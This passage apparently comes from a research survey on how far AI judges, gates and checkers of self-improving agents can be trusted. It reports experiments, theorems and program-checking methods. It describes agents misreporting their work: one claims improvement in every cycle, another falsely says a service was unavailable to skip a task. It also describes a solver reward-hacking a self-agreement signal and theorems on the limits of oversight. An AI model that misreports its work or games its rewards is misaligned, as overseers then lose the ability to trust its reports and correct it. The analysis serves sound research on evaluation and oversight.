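The judge saves very little work. In Jiapeng Li's simulations on the coding data, an audit of 80 tasks gave a 95% interval 14.9 points wide using only test results. Adding the judge's verdicts with a well-chosen weight λ narrowed it to 14.2 points, about 5%, while giving them full weight (λ = 1) widened it to 19.8 points. Two versions of an agent mostly solve the same issues, so only the issues where their results differ show which is better, and the judges' verdicts predicted those differences poorly. Choosing λ also requires enough data. With 20 audited tasks, the 95% intervals contained the right answer only 89.5% of the time, and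 Li suggests 40 tasks as a rough minimum.

Detecting a small improvement takes many more reference results. Suppose two versions differ by 5 points overall and have different results on 25% of tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a fixed benchmark of 300 tasks, the tester needs reference results on about 217 tasks, or 202 with a judge as informative as the typical one on AgentRewardBench. Showing that the new version will also do better on future tasks takes about 778, or 613 with the judge, and both are more than the benchmark contains. Where tests already exist and take few resources to run, it is simpler to run them on every task and leave the judge out of the comparison.

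Updating the tasks or the monitoring rules can uncover shortcuts that would rarely appear in a random sample, but it also changes what the score means. The developer should therefore also run the old version of the model on the updated tasks and apply the new rules to the records of its earlier attempts.

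## Experiments on loops with and without outside evidence

Fresh probes and paired audits need new reference results, which take time and money to produce. A developer might try to avoid this by using a stronger judge, or by letting the model and the judge improve together. The most direct test of whether this works is to run the same loop with and without outside evidence. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, nearly all of the 1,250 papers it surveys study improvement against a fixed external evaluator, so few show what happens without one.

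### A self-report, a stronger judge and an outside measurement

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a small website to increase sign-ups from simulated visitors. A program calculated the number of sign-ups from whether the site had a clear sign-up button, how large the page was, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was. The program ran on a separate network, and the researchers confirmed before each run that the agent could not reach it.

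The agent proposed one change per cycle for six cycles. A gate then kept the change or restored the previous version. The researchers ran each of three gates three times:

- The self-report gate accepted any change that the agent described as an improvement.
- The judge gate used a stronger language model, which read the files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts, but not the sign-up figures. Its prompt told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups.
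- The outside gate accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose.

The site started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Gate | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes accepted | Average peak sign-ups | Average final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
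| Outside measurement | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, so the self-report gate accepted everything. In one run, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three cycles. The agent then added a testimonial and other common marketing features, and sign-ups fell to 91.

The judge did better, with a Youden index of about 0.23. Park and Choi write that its acceptances were effectively independent of whether sign-ups rose. Their figures don't quite support this, although 18 verdicts are too few to measure the index well. The outside gate's perfect record is no evidence in its favour, because the same simulator made its decisions and scored them. The final sign-ups are more informative, but the three runs with the outside gate ended at 130, 117 and 92, so the ranking could change with more runs.

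Besides accepting or rejecting changes, the outside gate gave the agent the site's current number of sign-ups and how much the last change had raised or lowered it. In three further runs the agent received only the verdict, and final sign-ups averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 when it also received the numbers. Most of the advantage seems to come from the accept-or-reject decisions, though three runs can't rule out a modest benefit from the numbers.

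On a control task, the website had to meet five written requirements, such as including an email field and using 40 to 80 words of text. The judge accepted no unhelpful changes, while half of the changes accepted by the self-report gate achieved nothing. The judge could read everything that determined success, so it didn't need a separate measurement.

The size of the judge's disadvantage on the main task depends on how the researchers built the simulator. The judge could see that a change made the page larger, but not how heavily the simulator would penalise the increase. Park and Choi reply that plausible ideas often fail in experiments on real websites too. They also changed their definition of a wrong acceptance after registering their plan. The original definition counted only changes with exactly zero effect, and all three gates would have scored zero under it.

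The outside measurement was also narrow. When the agent removed an email verification step, simulated sign-ups rose by seven. The judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts. In the experiment, this rejection counts as a mistake, but the owner of a real site might well agree with the judge.

### Gating the data and grounding the reward

Outside evidence can enter training in two places. A data gate decides which tasks the model trains on. A grounded reward compares the model's answers to those tasks with reference results. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately.

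A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote short Python programs with inputs (as the proposer) and predicted what each program would print (as the solver). A gate ran every program twice and admitted it to the training pool only if it finished without an error and gave the same output both times. With the gate off, any response in the right format could enter the pool.

The solver's grounded reward was 1 for predicting the program's actual output and 0 otherwise. Under the alternative, a self-agreement reward, the solver answered each question 16 times, and each answer received the share of the 16 that matched it. If 12 answers were "7", each of those received 0.75, whether or not the program printed 7. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed. The grounded version of the proposer's reward compared the solver's answer with the program's actual output, and the ungrounded version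 compared it with the output the proposer had claimed.

The researchers repeated the experiment in a small artificial language where every program that runs returns exactly one whole number. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the artificial language.

| Data gate | Proposer reward | Solver reward | Python accuracy | Artificial language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
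| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Self-agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the gate on, training stayed stable under all three reward combinations, even when neither reward used a correct answer. Without the gate, training collapsed on Python under every combination.

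This is a case of learning with outside evidence, because the gate relies on a Python interpreter. The gate uses execution to check whether a question has a definite answer. This check doesn't give the solver the answer, but it removes the questions on which agreement would mean least.

Without the gate, the two solver rewards failed for different reasons. Under self-agreement, the solver could earn the full reward by giving the same wrong answer 16 times. The gap between its reward and its true accuracy approached 1.0, the largest possible, within about 200 training steps. Under the grounded reward, the reference results became unreliable because the pool filled with programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed, or side effects. Even a good prediction could then fail to match the reference result.

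The artificial language has no programs that run successfully but lack a stable answer, and there the solvers with grounded rewards stayed near their starting accuracy. The finding that no reward works without a gate therefore applies to Python, which does have such programs. Each score on the artificial language comes from 150 test questions, with a standard error of about 0.04, so 0.58 without the gate is indistinguishable from 0.60 with it.

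Adding outside evidence to only one role could do harm. When the solver's reward was self-agreement and the gate was off, grounding the proposer sped up the collapse on Python. Pu and colleagues suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver can more easily agree with itself. But on the artificial language, the run with the grounded proposer ended higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18.

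They then let the gate leak by admitting a fixed share of the programs that had failed its check. Neither role had a grounded reward in these runs. A 5% leak widened the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy in training from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate Python questions changed little, from 0.674 to 0.668. That accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak, then fell to 0.004 at 40%. The collapse did not show in a broader average over several kinds of question, which was 0.329 at the 40% leak, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

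The gate admits every valid program, so its Youden index is 1 minus the leak rate, or 0.6 at a 40% leak. Training collapsed at that leak rate, although Rad and colleagues found that models still improve at any index above zero. The two results are compatible because their index measures errors in the reward on a fixed set of tasks, while the gate's index measures errors in choosing the tasks, and the reward includes no reference result that could correct those errors.

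Even with a strict gate, learning levelled off late in training, when fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool.

### When the judge learns from the model it judges

The blog post *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) reports one researcher's experiment, which is small enough to measure every quantity exactly. The judged model produces sequences of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible outputs, each with a fixed true quality. The judge is a small neural network that starts with a partly accurate ranking of the outputs. In the baseline, the judged model trains on the judge's scores, and the judge updates on the model's latest outputs after every step.

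True quality rose in the first round and then barely improved, while the judge's scores kept rising. By the third round the model was producing nearly the same output every time, which left it little chance of finding anything better. Sarr ran each condition with five random starting points. Judge accuracy in the table is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality.

| Condition | Final true quality | Final judge accuracy |
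|---|---|---|
| Judge updates after every step | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Judge never updates | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Average of several judges | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Judge resets periodically | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Judge updates every tenth step | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| The same, plus correction from a small labelled set | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Continuous correction with true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

Continuous correction produced the best outputs, so the baseline had room to improve. But updating the judge less often achieved about half the gain with no new labels, and periodic correction from a labelled set added only a little more, so outside evidence was not the only thing that mattered. The judge that was never updated stayed far more accurate than the baseline judge, yet the outputs were hardly better.

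Some of these differences may be luck. One of the five baseline runs ended much worse than the others. Averaging several judges avoided that bad run and raised the mean to 1.747 without improving the best results, so part of the gain from slower updates could also come from avoiding a bad run. Sarr also tried several settings of each method and reported the best. The experiment shows that a judge's scores can rise while quality stalls, but its numbers are weak evidence about language models.

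### Learning only from one's own outputs

A simple mathematical model explains why a loop can remain consistent with its own data without improving. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a model that produces outputs with probabilities Q and a successor, with probabilities R, that trains to imitate them. The successor's average training loss is

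H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the entropy of the original outputs, which the successor cannot change. D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the successor's probabilities are from the original ones. It is zero only when R = Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of its predecessor, including all its errors.

Imitation from a limited sample is worse because it reduces diversity. Suppose each generation draws N outputs and adopts their observed frequencies as its new probabilities. The chance that two random outputs differ, a standard measure of diversity, is then multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each generation. With N = 100, it falls to about 37% of its original value after 100 generations.

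Zenil and colleagues compare this closed loop with one that mixes in outside data. If P is the true distribution and αₜ is the share of outside data in generation t, then

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ.

Each generation multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αₜ. Suppose an event has a true probability of 50% but the model initially estimates 80%. If we ignore sampling error and count generations from t = 0, the formula gives these results.

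| Share of outside data | Model's probability after 10 generations | Long-run probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 10% every time | 60.5% | 50% |
| 1/(t + 2) | 52.7% | 50% |
| 1/(t + 2)² | 66.4% | 65% |

The share of outside data can shrink towards zero and still remove the whole error, as long as the shares sum to infinity. In the last row, the shares shrink too quickly, and half of the original error remains. The calculation assumes that the outside data are correct.

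Outside evidence does not have to be training data. Zenil and colleagues point out that a chess program can learn entirely from games it plays against itself, because the rules determine who won. Similarly, a model can write its own programs and learn from how fast they run. Neither loop is closed, even though the model generates all its own examples.

### Improvement without benchmark scores

In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an apparent counterexample. Their agent attempts a task twice in each of three rounds. A judge running on the same language model inspects the results with tools. An editor then uses the judge's findings to propose new instructions, procedures and checklists for the agent and the judge. The model's weights never change, and the loop receives no benchmark scores or reference answers.

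The researchers tested the method on office workflows (AutomationBench), customer service for a bank (τ³ Banking) and professional documents (GDPval). The scores in the table are averages over three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The first two columns show the percentage of tasks passed. The third shows average marks from a language-model grader, so they are not execution evidence.

| Method | AutomationBench, 600 tasks | τ³ Banking, 97 tasks | GDPval, 133 tasks |
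|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3 | 35.1 | 70.8 |
| Initial judge picks from six attempts | 31.2 | 40.5 | 76.8 |
| Best competing method without scores | 33.7 | 45.4 | 80.1 |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0 | 49.5 | 82.4 |
| Verify by Doing, no new inspections | 34.3 | 46.0 | 80.5 |
| Verify by Doing, judge never changes | 35.4 | 47.1 | 81.1 |
| Another search method, with benchmark scores | 42.6 | 56.4 | 83.6 |

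The full method beat its best competitor by 2.3 to 4.1 points, and it also scored highest when tested with a second language model. Removing new inspections lowered scores by 1.9 to 3.5 points, and freezing the judge lowered them by 1.3 to 2.4. These drops are not much larger than the variation between runs (the full method's standard deviation was 1.4 to 2.1 points), but they occurred on all three benchmarks.

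A separate test gives clearer evidence that the judges improved. Lin and colleagues gave the initial and final judges the same six attempts at each AutomationBench task. The initial judges' choices passed 31.2% of the time, and the final judges' choices passed 35.8% of the time. Because the attempts were the same, the gain came entirely from better selection.

The judge still had plenty of outside evidence. It could query the saved state of the office applications, open finished documents and recalculate figures. In one task, the agent had to update customer records after an online seminar. It skipped the update and claimed that the record service was unavailable, and the judge at first accepted this claim. In the next round, the agent received new instructions and made the update. The judge then queried the saved state of both attempts and found the new record only in the second.

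The loop's updates also could not change the task requirements, the agent's permissions, the instructions for the editor and reviewer, or the acceptance rules. A new judge replaced the old one only if the reviewer preferred its report in both presentation orders. The reviewer ran on the same language model as the agent and the judge, so acceptance depended on that model's opinion instead of labelled anchors. Even the version without new inspections could read what the agent's tools had returned, so none of the arms was a closed loop.

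Reading the real state did not guarantee a correct verdict. In a finance task, the judge mistook the time a file was saved for the date of the report. It then replaced an output that passed the benchmark's checks with one that failed.

Benchmark scores would probably have helped further. The search method in the last row of the table passed 42.6% of AutomationBench tasks with the scores and 31.8% without them. But this difference exaggerates the scores' value as feedback, because the search also used them to choose the final output, which the researchers then graded by the same scores.

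Because the instructions reset after each task, the judge could change only twice. The experiment doesn't show whether it would remain reliable over hundreds of updates, where slow drift would matter most.

### What each study took away

| Study | Outside evidence removed | Outside evidence left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and Choi | Sign-up measurements | None about sign-ups | The gate kept harmful changes |
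| Pu and colleagues | Correct answers in the rewards | Execution in the data gate | Training stayed stable |
| Pu and colleagues | Execution in the data gate | Actual outputs in the rewards | Collapse on Python, little change on the artificial language |
| Sarr | True quality after the start | A partly accurate initial judge | Scores rose while quality stalled |
| Zenil and colleagues | All outside data | None | Perfect imitation, no improvement |
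| Lin and colleagues | Benchmark scores and reference answers | Saved state and fixed requirements | Improvement, but less than a search with scores achieved |

The loops that did well without reference answers still had evidence from execution. A developer without reference answers may therefore be able to check whether a program runs, whether it gives the same output twice and whether a record exists. These checks cannot establish that the work is right, but they can filter out tasks with no definite answer and expose claims about actions that never happened.

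## Who checks the checker: the regress and where it can stop

In the loops that did well, something outside them settled the facts, such as a Python interpreter or the saved state of an office application. But an interpreter can have bugs too, and if a judge needs a check, it is fair to ask why the check doesn't. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A judge deserves trust only if something trustworthy has checked it.
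2. Anything that checks a judge also gives verdicts that can be wrong, so it is a judge too.
3. The chain of checks can't go on forever, and judges can't vouch for one another in a circle.
4. Therefore, no judge deserves trust.

Philosophers call a similar argument about beliefs the regress of justification. The argument about checkers depends heavily on whether "trust" means a guarantee for every possible output or a known error rate on one kind of output. Premise 2 also treats all checkers alike, whether they are language models or ten lines of arithmetic. Three papers from 2026 prove theorems about parts of this argument.

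### No gate is right about every program

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a program that scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. A gate receives the old program p and a proposed replacement q, and must always stop and either accept or reject q. The ideal gate would accept q if and only if it scores higher than p.

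Suppose someone has built such a gate, and p outputs 0. An opponent can then write a program q that does the following:

1. It runs the gate on the pair (p, q).
2. It outputs 0 if the gate accepts q, and 1 if the gate rejects q.

If the gate accepts q, q outputs 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects q, q outputs 1 and the gate has rejected an improvement. The gate is wrong either way, so the ideal gate can't exist. The construction requires q to refer to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, shows that this is always possible.

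Several obvious repairs fail. A randomized gate can't keep its error rate at or below one third on every pair, because a deterministic program could try all its random choices and return the more likely verdict. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists. Requiring the search to find only one improvement among the proposals also fails if the program generating them can depend on the search.

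A gate can easily avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. A more useful compromise is to accept a change only if it comes with a valid proof that it is an improvement. This gate never falsely accepts a change, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many real improvements.

They also prove that limits on time and on the number of proposals make the problem solvable. The gate considers a fixed number of proposals, allows a fixed time to generate each one, and runs each for at most T steps. It returns the first that scores higher than the old program within T steps, or reports that there is none. The opponent's trick no longer works because q would have to run the whole gate inside itself. That takes more than T steps, since the gate itself simulates programs for up to T steps, so q runs out of time and scores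 0.

This guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes it fast enough on one more task and breaks another. After five updates, its measured score is 5, but the number of tasks it can solve at all has fallen from ten to five. Every update met the gate's criterion, and no one was trying to fool the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

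### Stacking overseers

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether a second system could check the first, a third the second, and so on. The systems in the paper's model repeatedly rewrite themselves, and checking one means deciding whether a safety property will survive its next rewrite. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide this for every system if rewriting can sometimes break the property.

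It then argues that adding overseers doesn't help. An overseer weaker than the system sees only part of its behaviour, so it can miss violations in the rest. An overseer that can represent all of the system's behaviour must itself be a general-purpose system, so whether it will stay reliable is also undecidable. Any finite stack of overseers therefore has an unchecked one at the top.

The argument has gaps when applied to judges in general. It assumes that every overseer keeps rewriting itself, but a developer can freeze a judge, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does for each epoch. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle the question for one fixed system in one fixed, finite environment.

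Undecidability also doesn't imply that this overseer can't be certified. No algorithm can answer the question for every system, but a proof about a particular overseer may still be possible. For example, a program that always answers "reject" never accepts an unsafe system, even if it is written in a language that can express any computation.

The paper shows that any checker that looks at a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs can miss a fault on other inputs. This limit applies to testing, but a checker can also reason about the code. For example, it can prove that a program returning x + x gives an even number for every whole number x without trying them all.

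Exhaustive search is also rarely practical. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which is finite but has around 10⁴⁴ positions. A judge that reads patches of exactly 1,000 characters, drawn from 90 symbols, has about 10¹⁹⁵⁴ possible inputs. Moser and colleagues' solution is useful because it covers a short list of proposals, not every output an agent could write.

### Keeping the total risk finite

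In *Information-Theoretic Limits*, the question is what happens when a gate has to make decisions indefinitely. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers an AI system that proposes one change to its own parameters after another. Let fₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the n-th change if it is unsafe, and tₙ the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens sets two requirements:

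f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + … is finite, and t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … is infinite.

The first requirement keeps the total risk bounded. For example, if fₙ = 0.01/n², the risks add up to about 0.016, so the chance of ever accepting an unsafe change is below 2%, even if every proposal is unsafe. The second means the gate doesn't eventually stop accepting improvements.

The paper contrasts two kinds of gate. A classifier measures some features of a change and predicts whether it is safe. A verifier accepts a change only when it has a proof of safety. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features that the classifier sees, then

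tₙ ≤ C × fₙ^β,

where C and β are constants and β is between 0 and 1. Making the classifier stricter therefore also makes it accept fewer safe changes. Scrivens proves that if fₙ shrinks like 1/n² or any other power of n above 1, the sum of the tₙ is finite too, so a classifier can't meet both requirements. This needs a further condition on how much the two groups overlap, and the basic version assumes that the overlap never changes.

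The effect can be large over a finite run. Suppose the feature values of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. Over a million changes with a total risk budget of 1, the classifier can accept only one in a million unsafe changes. At that threshold it accepts about 0.0087% of safe changes, or 87 if all million were safe. A verifier that could prove half of them safe would accept 500,000.

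The example verifier starts from parameters that are known to be safe by some margin. It also uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the system's behaviour can change for a given change in its parameters. Dividing the margin by this constant gives a radius, and any parameter change smaller than the radius is safe.

Scrivens tested this on GPT-2, a small language model, and defined a change as "safe" if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its usual value. All 50 changes tested inside the radius were safe, and the gate accepted an estimated 35% of safe changes. But Scrivens estimated the Lipschitz constant from random trials, with a safety factor of five, so the guarantee of zero errors depends on that estimate. The 50 results alone are consistent with a false acceptance rate of up to about 6% at 95% confidence.

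The verifier in this example is also a classifier, a yes-or-no rule based on the size of the change. The theorem doesn't apply to it because no unsafe change is as small as the ones it accepts, so the overlap assumption fails for this feature. The distinction between classifiers and verifiers therefore matters less than whether the gate has access to a feature that separates some safe changes from all unsafe ones.

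More measurements can also help if the overlap comes from noise. Averaging 23 independent measurements would put the centres about 4.8 standard deviations apart, and the same strict threshold would accept about half of the safe changes. Averaging doesn't help when a blind spot causes the same wrong answer every time.

The theorem also doesn't cover risks that shrink more slowly, such as 1/(n log² n). The gate from *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* allocates its error budget on almost exactly this schedule. A classifier's total is still limited over any finite run, but the limit may not matter if there are few changes. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, for example, replaced its code reviewer only 11 times.

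### What the theorems don't show

These are worst-case results about gates that have to handle any program or an endless series of changes. They don't estimate how often one judge with fixed limits will be wrong about one kind of task. The ARE Verifier, for example, accepted only one or two of roughly 310 wrong trajectories. That result is compatible with Moser and colleagues' theorem, which establishes only that a bad case exists for every gate. Their bad case has to run the gate inside itself, which time limits prevent.

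The theorems rule out the strongest kind of trust, a guarantee that an automated judge will be right about everything an unrestricted program might do. They have little bearing on whether a judge wrongly accepts fewer than 2% of a coding agent's patches, which a developer would need to measure.

All three papers are unreviewed preprints. Moser and colleagues have published computer-checked proofs of their three main theorems, so their mathematics is less open to doubt than its relevance to a particular judge. They acknowledge that their result about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem from 1953.

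They also point out that their theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a program that is guaranteed to stop. This leaves room for outside evidence, but doesn't show that the person or the evidence is right.

### A checker simpler than the program it checks

The regress becomes less of a problem when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Suppose a program multiplies two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, A and B, and claims that the product is C. The ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds' test, which dates from the 1970s, checks the answer without repeating them:

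1. Choose a column r of 1,000 random zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two answers differ.

If C is correct, the answers always match. As a small example, take

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8] and a claimed product C = [19 22; 43 51],

where semicolons separate the rows. The last entry should be 50. With r = (0, 1), the true product gives (22, 50) and C gives (22, 51), so the test catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both give (19, 43), and the test misses it. Two of the four possible choices of r expose the mistake.

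A wrong product never does better than this. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry d that isn't zero, in some row i and column j. The i-th entry of Dr is then

d × rⱼ + (terms that don't involve rⱼ).

Whatever the other random digits are, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes this total by d, so it can't be zero both times. At least half of all choices of r therefore expose the error. With 20 independent trials, the chance of missing it is at most

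(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

which is below one in a million. Each trial takes about three million multiplications, so all 20 take 60 million, or 6% of the original work.

This bound applies to every wrong product, including one designed to deceive, so it stays valid if the program changes, unlike a judge's measured error rate. But it requires random numbers that the program can't predict. If the tester always used r = (1, 0) in the small example, the program could put anything in the second column undetected.

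In *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1995) developed this idea into a general theory of program checking. A checker examines one answer at a time rather than proving the whole program correct. Under the definition in UC Davis' *Lecture 10*, it must always pass a program that is correct on all inputs, and it must report a bug with very high probability if the program's answer to the current input is wrong. Blum and Kannan also require the checker to be substantially faster than the program, so it can't repeat the same calculation.

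Sorting shows how a checker depends on a complete definition of the task. If a program sorts [3, 1, 2] and returns [1, 1, 1], the numbers are in order but two of them have disappeared. UC Davis' *Lecture 11* describes a second check, which turns each list into a polynomial and compares the two at random points. For x = 10, the input gives

(10 − 3)(10 − 1)(10 − 2) = 504,

while the output gives (10 − 1)³ = 729, so the lists differ. Two different lists of 1,000 numbers give polynomials that agree at fewer than 1,000 points. If the tester picks x at random from a billion values, the chance of missing the difference is below one in a million.

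The same lecture points out that the proof for matrix multiplication assumes exact arithmetic. Ordinary computers round decimals, so a practical checker has to allow small differences, and someone has to choose how large a difference to accept. HASE's circle-packing evaluator failed because of this kind of choice.

There is no comparable test for whether a patch fixes a bug, because the bug report doesn't define every correct result. Part of the judgment can still be made easy to check. A judge that rejects a patch could be required to supply an input on which the patch fails, and an ordinary program could then run the patch on that input. Yao and colleagues' audit worked this way, though a model still had to decide whether the task required the expected result. The same method can't check a judge's decision to accept a patch, because no single input can prove that the patch is correct.

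### A small kernel that checks every proof

Proof assistants also separate finding an answer from checking it. In Lean, people or AI systems write mathematical proofs in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. The software that finds the proofs can be large and unreliable, because the kernel should reject any invalid step. Experts can inspect the kernel once and rely on it for every later proof until someone changes it.

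In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes using Lean to direct a small group of AI agents for five weeks. The agents worked on mathematics, a compiler and a processor design, and produced more than 320,000 lines of Lean for the mathematics alone. No person reviewed the proofs. Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the record, while his numbered log of other errors reached 256.

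Those errors included claims that went beyond what a measurement supported, outdated citations and faulty formal statements. Hickey concludes that the errors were in the statements and designs, where he focused his attention. He classified only the first 78 log entries by type, so the exact proportions are unknown.

The figure of zero incorrect proofs follows from the design, because the kernel decides which proofs enter the record. A mistake in the kernel would not show up in this count. Hickey did check that every theorem relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, since an agent could otherwise prove almost anything by adding a convenient assumption. The source is his unreviewed preprint about his own project.

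A valid proof can still establish the wrong thing. A proof that a sorting program always returns numbers in order would also hold for a program that always returns an empty list. Hickey therefore wrote requirements before the work started and did not allow agents to weaken a statement to make it easier to prove. The agents also produced simpler restatements, and the kernel confirmed that each followed from the original. A restatement could therefore be weaker than what the agents had proved but not stronger, though the reader still has to decide whether it is the right claim.

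The kernel also covered only part of the processor. In the first submitted design, 288 of the 902 flip-flops, which each store one bit, came from designs generated and checked in Lean. Agents wrote the code for the other 614 directly. Separate tools checked that later versions of the design matched earlier ones. No physical chip existed when Hickey wrote the paper.

The kernel also could not check his measurements. The project calculated how much verification added to its costs, but withdrew the figure the same day because another run changed it by a factor of 52.

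Inspecting the kernel ends the regress without fully proving everything beneath it. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Mathematicians have to accept some axioms for reasons other than proof, such as long experience using them.

### When independent checkers help

A developer who can't find a simple checker might use several imperfect ones and accept an output only if they all accept it. Suppose two checkers each accept 10% of wrong patches. If their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of them. In general, if f is their shared false acceptance rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors on wrong patches, the chance that both accept one is

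f² + ρ × f(1 − f).

| Correlation between errors | Wrong patches that both accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

Even a moderate correlation between the two checkers' errors removes much of the benefit of adding the second. The second checker also increases the number of correct patches rejected. If each checker independently rejects 10% of correct patches, 19% will be rejected by at least one.

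Repeating Freivalds' test reduces its chance of error multiplicatively because each trial uses new random numbers. Running the same language-model judge 20 times doesn't have the same effect, because repetition can't catch a fault that the judge always misses.

Writing checkers separately doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without working together. They ran the versions on a million random inputs. Most versions rarely failed, but on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Different programmers made mistakes on the same inputs because some inputs were harder to handle correctly.

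Writing a checker that uses a different method may help more than having a different author write it. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) discusses checking Quicksort, a fast sorting method, by also sorting the input with the slower Bubblesort and comparing the results. An error gets through only if both programs produce the same wrong list. The post adds that the checker's faults should ideally be uncorrelated with those of the program it monitors. But both programs could still be based on the same misunderstanding of the task, for example about whether to keep repeated numbers.

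A claim of independence also needs evidence. Knight and Leveson could count shared failures only because they treated another program's answers as correct.

### Where the trust moves

| Way to stop the regress | What needs less trust | What still needs trust |
|---|---|---|
| Freivalds' test | The program that multiplied the matrices | The definition of the product, the checker's short code and its random numbers |
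| A proof kernel | The person or model that found the proof | The statement, the kernel and the axioms |
| Several checkers | Any single checker | The assumption that they rarely miss the same errors |

Premise 2 of the regress is true in the sense that each of these checkers can be wrong, but that doesn't make them equally hard to trust. People can inspect a few lines of arithmetic or a fixed kernel much more thoroughly than a large language model, and many developers can rely on the same inspection.

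For a coding agent's patches, the hidden tests serve as the simple checker, and running them requires no opinion about the patch. But someone had to turn the bug report into expected results, so we still have to trust that person's reading of the report. We also have to trust the software that runs the tests and, if the judge helped write them, that the tests don't share the judge's mistakes.

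## Conditions under which the evidence is sufficient

How much outside evidence a judge needs depends on what the judge is used for. Choosing between two versions of an agent, filtering training data and approving a single output each require a different guarantee.

Even an inaccurate judge can rank two versions correctly if its error rates are the same for both. But a judge that misjudges only 2% of each version's outputs can reverse a real three-point difference if its errors favour the worse version.

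For filtering training data, the main question is how many bad examples get through. Pu and colleagues' training runs, for example, tolerated a 20% leak in the data gate but collapsed at 40%.

An average error rate can't certify a single output, because it doesn't show which outputs the judge gets wrong. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes a small trained component of a language model that answers questions by following chains of statements in repeated loops. The component was right on all 3,000 random test cases when it ran until it settled. In use, however, the model reads the answer after a limited number of loops, and by then the component was still wrong on chains of four or more statements. A proof-based check rejected it because of the loop count, which the random tests could not cover. The same method proved 23 other trained components correct for inputs of any size, within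 stated limits. The proofs take the component's input as given, so how well the model reads the text must still be measured.

### A combined bound on the judge's error

For uses that depend on an average, we can combine the problems from earlier sections into one bound. Each step is a standard inequality, but the bound isn't a published theorem about judges.

1. The judge can be wrong about a probe only if it disagrees with the reference result or the reference result is itself wrong. Its error rate on probes is therefore at most its rate of disagreement plus the reference's error rate.
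2. The tester sees the disagreement only on a finite suite, which the developer may have used before. The true rate of disagreement can be higher by the sampling and leakage term, which comes from the inequality of Dwork and colleagues for reused test data.
3. The model's current outputs may differ from the probes. Let the distance between them be the largest difference in the probability that they assign to any set of outputs. The judge's mistakes are one such set, so its error rate can rise by at most this distance.

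With high probability, then,

true error on current outputs ≤ observed disagreement + sampling and leakage + distance + reference error.

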